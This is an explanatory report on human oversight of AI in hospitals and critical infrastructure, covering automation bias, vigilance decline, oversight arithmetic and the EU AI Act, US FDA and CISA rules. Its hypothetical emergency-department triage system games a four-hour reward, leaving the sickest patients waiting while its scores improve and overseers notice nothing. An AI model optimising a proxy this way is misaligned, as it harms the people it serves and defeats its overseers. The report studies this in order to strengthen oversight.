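# Human oversight of automated decisions in healthcare and critical infrastructure

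## What human overseers do and which errors they are meant to catch

Human oversight of automated decisions means that an organisation assigns people to watch a system and gives them a way to stop it. Hospitals use AI to flag bleeding on head scans, insurers to review treatment requests, grid operators to balance supply and demand, and transport firms to drive cars. In each setting, the last safeguard is often a doctor, reviewer or operator who can overrule the system.

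Human oversight assumes that the overseer will recognise a bad decision on seeing it. This is often reasonable when the cause is a broken sensor or a garbled record, but much less reasonable when the system has become very good at pursuing the wrong target.

### Watching and stepping in

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people are assigned as overseers. They monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

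Human oversight is deliberate, so a colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count as an overseer. Somebody has to hold the role, with training and time for it. An overseer may intervene by correcting one output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior or sending the whole system back for retraining.

In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool highlights suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reads the same scan, decides that the tool is wrong and changes the report. The radiologist is both a user of the tool and its overseer, while other staff may monitor the tool's results over weeks. Oversight of this sort can aim at a safe handover when the system reaches its limits, at detecting errors, or at joint performance better than either person or machine achieves alone. The last aim is the most demanding because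 the overseer must leave good decisions in place as well as stop bad ones.

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop systems differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it, so a radiology report isn't final until a radiologist signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so an automated grid system keeps running even if its operator looks away. Real systems fall along a range between the two, and many carry out routine decisions automatically but hold doubtful ones for approval.

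### Rewards, proxies and errors that score as success

Some of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is training in which a system learns which actions earn the most reward over time. At each step the system receives a description of the situation, called the state. It selects an action, the situation changes, and a number called the reward comes back. The rule that links states to actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of a sum:

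G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The developers choose γ, a number between 0 and 1, to set how much later rewards count. If they care about something that never shows up in the rewards, training puts no pressure on the policy to protect it.

Real goals are often hard to quantify, so developers train systems to improve a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For example, a hypothetical emergency department trains a system to choose which patient a doctor sees next. The real goal is to minimize the harm from waiting. Waiting times alone do not measure that harm, so the department rewards the system with one point for each patient whom a doctor finishes treating within four hours of arrival. The state is the list of waiting patients, with their complaints and waiting times, and the action is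 the choice of the next patient.

Suppose one doctor is free and three patients have each waited three and a quarter hours, leaving 45 minutes before they reach the four-hour limit. Two have sprained wrists that take 15 minutes each to treat, and the third has abdominal pain that takes 40 minutes. If the doctor treats the abdominal pain first, the department earns one point, because the remaining five minutes aren't enough to treat either wrist. A policy that maximises points would therefore treat both wrists first, earning two points, and the patient with abdominal pain would miss the limit.

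Once the third patient has waited four hours, treating them earns nothing, so the policy puts everyone a doctor can still treat in time ahead of them. This patient, who may have appendicitis, waits until the department is quiet.

This is misaligned optimisation, which means successfully pursuing a proxy where it conflicts with the real goal. The department picked the proxy because shorter waits are usually better for patients, but it conflicts with the real goal for people who need a long examination, who are often the sickest. The decision to leave the third patient waiting is a reward-driven error, meaning a wrong decision that misaligned optimisation produces. The same kind of error can occur without reinforcement learning, for example in a system that predicts a poor stand-in for the real goal, or with a contractor whose pay depends on one.

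A reward-driven error differs from a random fault, such as a clerk mistyping an arrival time. The typing error can affect any patient, may move that patient up or down the queue, and is sometimes obviously wrong, as when the arrival time is in the future. The reward-driven error recurs whenever the same circumstances do, and it always works against the same kind of patient. A nurse who sees a patient with a sprained wrist at the top of the list after more than three hours' wait sees a defensible choice. Meanwhile, the share of patients treated within four hours, which the department uses to judge the system, rises.

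A fault can be systematic, as when a badly calibrated scanner reads too high for everyone. That kind of error lowers the system's score once somebody compares the scanner's readings with those of a good instrument. The emergency department's error instead improves the score, so more training on the four-hour reward would tend to make it more frequent.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

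Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that anyone who meets all four is effective and that anyone who lacks even one is not. These conditions come from asking when a person can reliably reduce a risk.

Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A control-room operator with a broken stop button lacks it, as does a doctor who can click "reject" on a recommended order in software that sends the order anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options. An overseer may also lack causal power if the chance to override lasts only a split second.

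Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not perfectly, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a control-room failure during the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The gap is different in the invented emergency department, where the nurse can see every patient and every waiting time but may not know that a patient past four hours is worth zero points.

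Self-control means that overseers can decide on a course of action and follow it through. An operator who has not slept for two nights may fail even with a working stop button and a clear display. Sterz and colleagues also include dull work as a threat to self-control. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, oversight still fails, though the fault lies in the job rather than the operator.

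Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. An overseer may lack such intentions because of ill will, but other causes are probably more common. A doctor who must file a report after each override may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid the paperwork. Conflicting duties have a similar effect. If the emergency department also judges its nurses on the four-hour figure, a nurse overseeing the system is working towards the same wrong target as the system and has a reason to welcome the decisions that should be stopped.

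Sterz and colleagues derive these conditions from conceptual argument. They deliberately leave words like "sufficient" open because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions tool require different amounts of knowledge and power. A hospital can therefore use the conditions to find a weak point in its oversight, but not to predict how many errors an overseer will catch.

An overseer's tasks can compete for time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student answers. The experts had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and look there. That approach is sensible for known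 weaknesses, but less useful against a misaligned reward, which may cause errors where the system appears strong.

### Misplaced trust

Even an overseer who has the right information on the screen may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert, despite other available evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is following a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

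Skitka tested both with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could err but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

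Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Blind faith does not explain this well, because the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time.

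Yet the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. Removing it would have prevented most of the omissions but caused more mistakes in total. Automation bias alone therefore doesn't justify rejecting automation, but it is a strong reason not to rely on users to correct the errors automation leaves.

Skitka's experiment also made errors easier to catch than reward-driven errors would be. The experimenters planted isolated faults, and an accurate gauge next to each wrong instruction contradicted it. The nurse in the emergency department has no gauge that shows harm from waiting. Experts may do better than the students in the experiment, but the evidence on clinicians depends heavily on the task.

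In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey find that operators become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, as they do on most hospital wards. Sterz and colleagues add that it is rational to attend to something else when a system works reliably. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study of cars, aircraft and missile defences, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, even when users are highly trained.

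### Long watches and rare errors

A second weakness is that overseers' attention declines over time, even when they try to maintain it. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for brief, occasional signals. They detected fewer as the watch went on, with a robust drop after the first half hour. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a Dalhousie University review of the research since then, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging Mackworth's participants to be especially attentive had no effect. Reminding hospital staff to stay vigilant after a missed error is therefore unlikely to help.

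Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates two possibilities: observers may become less able to tell a signal from noise (a loss of sensitivity), or they may require stronger evidence before they report one (a change of criterion). In the 1960s Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a change of criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. The Dalhousie review gives weight to a third explanation, that observers sometimes stop looking for a while. That would lower both correct detections and false alarms, and in the data it resembles a mixture of the other two.

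In three sets of results that the review reproduces, observers at first caught between about 67% and 85% of signals. By the end, one group caught about 75% and the other two just over half. That decline is serious for a safety system, but observers still caught more than half of the signals. The size of the decline also depends on the task. In a monitoring study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men watched displays with 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours, and their responses slowed over time only with 16 targets.

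People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found a steeper drop in detection in data from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

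The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, also occurs in clinical work, where more is at stake than in a computer game. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment that added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% in the session, where half the cases contained it, according to the trade report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Attempts to reduce the effect through training or nudges have mostly been disappointing, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

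In this report, oversight fatigue means the decline in an overseer's attention under long monitoring, rare errors or too many alerts. Improving a system makes its errors rarer, so the remaining ones are harder for the overseer to catch.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and on flight decks. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

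Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may be inexperienced by the time the machine fails, when the job requires more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. In manual plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic controller acts on very little information. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which need the fewest interventions, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

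Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work and says it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to watch a nearly eventless display effectively for more than about half an hour. Given the detection curves above, "impossible" is too strong. An automatic alarm is the obvious remedy, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they will, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

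Bainbridge's argument about checking decisions bears most directly on reward-driven errors. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are acceptable. But if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

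That conclusion holds when the overseer can only repeat the same calculation more slowly, but not when the overseer can observe something the reward leaves out. In the emergency department, the policy follows its rules flawlessly, so checking its calculations would reveal nothing. A nurse who sees that a patient is grey and sweating has evidence about the real goal. Human oversight of a misaligned system depends on such evidence, and on whether anyone has the time and authority to act on it.

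Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, whereas a reward-driven error tends to be hard to notice.

### The arithmetic of catching errors

Two rates measure how well an overseer distinguishes wrong decisions from correct ones. The detection rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the overseer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of its correct decisions that the overseer stops. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong, and its overseer has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

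The overseer stops 8 of the 10 wrong decisions and 99 of the 990 right ones. Only 8 of these 107 stops, or about 7.5%, are correct. A person who is quite good at telling right decisions from wrong ones is thus mistaken in more than nine stops out of ten, because right decisions are so much more common.

In general, if p is the share of decisions that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of stops that are right is

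pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

As errors become rarer, p falls and the second term comes to make up most of the denominator. The table uses 10,000 decisions so that the counts are whole numbers. Its last two rows also change the overseer.

| Invented case | Wrong decisions | Stops | Wrong decisions stopped | Wrong decisions missed | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 wrong; d = 80%, f = 10% | 100 | 1,070 | 80 | 20 | 7.5% |
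| 1 in 1,000 wrong; d = 80%, f = 10% | 10 | 1,007 | 8 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 wrong; overseer grows reluctant, d = 50%, f = 2% | 10 | 205 | 5 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100 wrong; errors look like right decisions, d = 10%, f = 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 1% |

When errors are ten times rarer, the overseer makes almost as many stops as before, but about 125 are false for each correct one. An overseer who learns that nearly every stop was a mistake will tend to demand stronger evidence, which is the change of criterion described in the vigilance research. In the third row, the overseer has made this change and causes far less disruption, but now misses half the errors.

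Oversight does more good than harm when pdL is greater than (1 − p)fc, where p is the share of decisions that are wrong, d and f are the shares of wrong and right decisions that overseers stop, L is the harm averted by stopping a wrong decision, and c is the harm done by stopping a right one. If overseers are eight times as likely to stop a wrong decision as a right one, L must be more than about 12 times c when 1 decision in 100 is wrong, and about 125 times c when 1 in 1,000 is wrong. A missed haemorrhage may easily meet this condition when a false stop takes a radiologist two minutes. The condition is harder to meet for a power plant, because halting one unnecessarily does much more harm.

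The last row of the table applies to the worst reward-driven errors, where a wrong decision, taken by itself, looks exactly like a right one. The overseer can't tell them apart and stops both at the same rate. Stopping more decisions catches more errors, but only in the proportion that stopping decisions at random would. Reviewing the same information more carefully doesn't help. New information would help, either about the patient or about the pattern across many patients, which an aggregate audit (a check of many decisions together) might reveal.

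A single overall detection rate can hide an overseer's failure to catch reward-driven errors. If 8 of the 10 wrong decisions in the first example were random faults and 2 were reward-driven, an overseer who caught every fault but missed both reward-driven errors would still have a detection rate of 80%. Adding a second overseer may not fix this. Two people who each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but they would still miss 20% if both missed the same cases because those cases look reasonable to anybody.

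### Blame without control

An overseer who misses an error may be blamed for it despite having had limited control over the failure. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the nearest human operator similarly protects the technical system's reputation by absorbing the blame.

Elish's main example is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing it primarily to human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse by shutting off the pumps, but objects to accounts that blame only them and leave out the people who designed a control room without a water gauge and the managers who had tolerated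 clogged filters for weeks. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention likewise turned to the safety driver, who faced possible criminal charges.

Elish chose these famous accidents to illustrate a concept, so they cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed. But the blame in these cases is hard to reconcile with the account of Sterz and colleagues, in which causal power, epistemic access and self-control make a person morally responsible. On that account, an operator who could not have known the water level was not fully responsible for failing to act on it.

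Reward-driven errors make the mismatch easier to overlook. An ordinary malfunction can leave evidence such as a jammed valve, but in the emergency department investigators would find that the system had performed well on every measure the department tracked and that a nurse had approved the list.

Overseers without a meaningful choice may feel their lack of control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than those who had one. Hospital overseers who are given a button but no real alternative may therefore be blamed for outcomes they neither control nor feel responsible for.

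## What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but under an amendment made in July 2026, hospitals and grid operators do not have to comply with that requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the closest equivalents are voluntary advice for industrial plants and a rule that exempts some medical software from regulation if clinicians can check its reasoning. To prevent reward-driven errors, such rules would have to require somebody to check that a system is pursuing the right target, and few of them clearly require this.

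### What the provider must build

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly binds the provider. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The article does not define "effectively", and it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate.

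Under the article's second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. Reward-driven errors arise when people use the system as intended, so they fall within the article's purpose.

Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the maker of a scan-reading tool might hide the AI's result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, or recommend in the manual that a senior colleague re-read a sample of scans each week.

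The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

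Points (d) and (e) give the overseer the power to change what happens, so a "reject" button that does nothing would be good evidence of a breach. Point (a) is less helpful when the system has the wrong target, because it describes faults. In the invented emergency department, the policy leaves the same kind of patient waiting every day, just as its reward implies, and a nurse looking for unexpected performance would find none. It would help the nurse if the provider listed among the system's "limitations" that the reward gives no value to patients who have waited more than four hours, but the clause does not expressly require providers to disclose a reward.

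Point (b) names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a statute. It requires the provider only to make awareness of the bias possible, not to reduce the bias. Awareness did little to help Skitka's students, who knew that their aid could err and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects the causes of automation bias in a system's design and the context of its use. For instance, the hospital, not the tool's maker, decides how many scans a radiologist reads per hour. They question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly, and propose that technical standards refer to the research on it.

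The last paragraph of Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, with exceptions for police and border work. Medicine and infrastructure have no such rule, so one overseer may be enough there.

### What the hospital or grid operator must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements match three of the four conditions for effective oversight fairly well, but leave out the overseer's intentions. A hospital could comply while appointing a nurse to oversee the system whose appraisal depends on the four-hour figure.

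Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and, where they control the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

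The duty to suspend addresses reward-driven errors better than anything in Article 14 because it covers systems that staff are using correctly. But it applies only once the deployer has a reason for concern, and a department whose figures are improving is unlikely to have one. An aggregate audit of the logs could provide that reason, but Article 26 requires deployers only to keep the logs and does not expressly require them to search for patterns.

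Article 72 separately requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. The data they choose to collect will affect whether they discover a wrong target. The emergency department's system would appear to work if its provider tracked only waiting times, but records of burst appendixes might show that it does not.

### Which systems count, and from when

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Legislators postponed the Act's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before those rules would have begun to apply.

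There are now two dates, an earlier one for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and a later one for products that already need outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure as an example of an Annex III use and medical devices as an example of an Annex I product.

| System | Basis for high-risk status | Oversight duties apply from |
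|---|---|---|
| Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Public decisions on eligibility for healthcare; risk assessment and pricing of health insurance | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment, such as many scan-reading tools | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
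| Cars, trains and aircraft | Annex I, Section B | No direct application; sector laws are to adopt matching requirements |

The earlier date would apply to the invented emergency department. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product with an AI safety component, so the later date applies to it. Annex III does not mention a private insurer's review of individual treatment requests.

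The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system no longer counts if its users rely on it solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience. It still counts if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety.

This exception covers breakdowns more clearly than it covers software that works but optimises for the wrong goal. A grid controller would probably qualify anyway, because a breakdown would be dangerous. But suppose a water company uses AI to schedule maintenance crews and rewards it for cutting overtime. A crash would hurt nobody, because planners would go back to the old rota, but when the software works, it may save overtime by putting off inspections that matter. The provider could describe the software's purpose as service efficiency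 and argue that Article 14 does not apply.

Many older systems will also be exempt, because the requirements apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a scan-reading tool in July 2028 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers therefore have a reason not to correct a bad reward, because redesigning the system to do so may end the exemption.

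The duties for medical devices could still be reduced. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, and in those areas it may limit the corresponding parts of the AI Act, including Article 14.

### Guidelines and standards

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026).

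According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts make clear that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status, because it doesn't change what the system is for. For example, a supplier cannot avoid the rules by arguing that a doctor signs every report.

The May drafts explain which systems need oversight but not how to carry it out. The Omnibus provides for separate Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include both oversight articles. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

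Technical standards may matter more than guidelines, because the EU AI Act presumes that a system conforming to a "harmonised" standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow.

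Whoever writes that standard will largely decide what "effectively" means. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about this work.

### Where the AI Act comes closest to the target

The provisions that come closest to checking a system's target are outside the oversight articles. Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for. Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. Article 9 requires them to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test the system against metrics suited to its intended purpose.

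Together, these provisions would require the maker of the emergency department's system to write down the four-hour reward and consider whether it could harm patients. A conscientious maker would probably find the problem, but a less conscientious one could define the system's intended purpose as treating more patients within four hours, and the system would then pass a test against that figure.

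Under the EU AI Act, providers assess their own compliance for Annex III uses other than biometrics, so nobody else has to read the technical documentation before a system reaches a hospital. Some medical devices do need outside assessment, and an independent assessor reads the documentation for those. In both cases, the Act doesn't require the provider to give the full documentation to the person overseeing the system, such as a nurse. That person receives instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks but need not state the reward it was trained to maximize.

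### Advice for power plants and waterworks

Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as turbines, pumps and railway signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives voluntary advice on using AI in these systems. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US and Australia, published it in December 2025. The lead US agency was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

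The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they recommend requiring a person to intervene at certain points, based for example on safety thresholds or another sensor's output. They also say plants should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

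This advice gives more weight to human weaknesses than Article 14 does. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and that people who rely on AI lose the skills to run equipment without it, much as Bainbridge argued. They recommend comparing false positives with the base rate of true positives, and training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings and their own senses. Of all their suggestions, checking other evidence would help most when an AI is optimizing for the wrong target, because it may give the overseer information that the reward leaves out.

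CISA and its partners also recommend checking continuously that AI systems meet "the organization's objectives and regulatory requirements". That is close to a check on the target, if the organisation has measured its objectives well. The document's fictional example shows how this could go wrong. A company uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and counts the project a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and equipment effectiveness rises by 10%. The only risk listed in the example is that workers might replace equipment too early.

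Skipping maintenance is one way to cut maintenance costs. The downtime figure guards against this to some extent, but a neglected generator may run for years before it fails, and by then the project may already have met its targets. The agencies suggest monitoring such a system with an alarm for predictions that are statistical outliers. This would not help much if the system has undervalued maintenance from the first day, because its bad advice would look normal.

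A 2025 California bill, Senate Bill 833 by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor certain AI systems in real time and approve the systems' plans and actions before they were carried out. The bill did not become law that year.

Such a rule gives the overseer a great deal of causal power, since nothing happens without consent, but it does little to improve epistemic access. An operator who approves hundreds of sensible actions a day will come to expect the next one to be sensible too, and an action that serves the wrong target will usually look sensible. Approving individual actions also doesn't require anyone to examine the objective behind them.

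### Medical software that a clinician can check

In US law, the role left to the clinician's judgement helps determine which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

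The FDA explained these conditions in its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. It considered automation bias more likely when software offers one specific answer instead of a list of options, and when a decision is urgent. It therefore treated software that gave a single answer as a device. The FDA relaxed this position in a January 2026 revision. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The requirement for independent review remains because it is in the statute.

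The relaxation is reasonable where only one option is appropriate, because adding bad options would help nobody. But someone has to make that judgment, and a developer who relies on a poor proxy may be confidently wrong.

Independent review could be better than a stop button for finding out that an algorithm predicts the wrong thing. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that developers describe, in plain language, the algorithm's logic, the data used to develop it and the results of clinical validation. A doctor who reads that a "risk score" predicts future spending has a fair chance of noticing the problem.

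But the rule concerns only what the developer intends clinicians to be able to review. It does not require anyone to do the review, and a busy clinician may never open the description. Because software that meets the conditions avoids FDA review, the clinician may be the only check on it. Software that fails them is generally a device, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective for its intended use. Billing, scheduling and other administrative software falls outside the definition of a device, although financial targets are particularly likely to shape it.

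### The case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight fail to help and also do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

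Green argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and are poor at telling the two apart, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning do not reliably help. If this is right, a human overseer reassures people without protecting them. Green also argues that once oversight is mandated, agencies can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and point to the overseer as the safeguard, while front-line staff take the blame for errors.

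The evidence for the first step is strong, but it does not justify saying "cannot" in every case. Detection declined in the vigilance experiments but did not collapse, and a radiologist has a scan to compare with the AI's answer. Green's claim is more convincing for reward-driven errors, because the overseer may have nothing to compare the decision with.

The second step is harder to prove because it depends on what agencies would have done without a mandate. Some would have refused the algorithm, and others would have used it without oversight. The attitude that worries Green does exist. A critic quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Gaube and colleagues, who support human oversight, also warn that poor design can create an illusion of control.

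Green would replace these mandates with "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This would come much closer to checking the algorithm's target, because it is hard to justify an algorithm without explaining what it optimises and why. The process would be slow, however, and reviewers could still accept a plausible proxy.

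Defenders of the AI Act can argue that a duty to enable oversight can have practical effect. An inspector can press the stop button, count the staff on a night shift and read the logs. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Effectiveness can also be measured, at least in principle. If it means a reduction in harm, as Gaube and colleagues propose, a provider could run a trial with and without an overseer. If overseers in the trial missed nine out of ten errors, the provider would struggle to argue that people can "effectively" oversee the system.

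Such a trial is hard to run because measuring a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 wrong decisions. If 1 decision in 100 is wrong, the tester must either wait for about 10,000 decisions or plant errors. Planting them makes errors more common than in ordinary work and therefore easier to catch, as happened with the cancers in the mammography experiment.

The tester also needs to know which decisions were wrong. A later scan or a panel of specialists can confirm a missed haemorrhage. For a reward-driven error, the tester needs an independent measure of the real goal, such as harm to patients who waited, because the system's own score counts the error as a success. A regulator that required such a measure would make the provider check the system's target, and could then compare the system's decisions directly with the measure, without waiting for an overseer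 to notice an error.

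## A care programme algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

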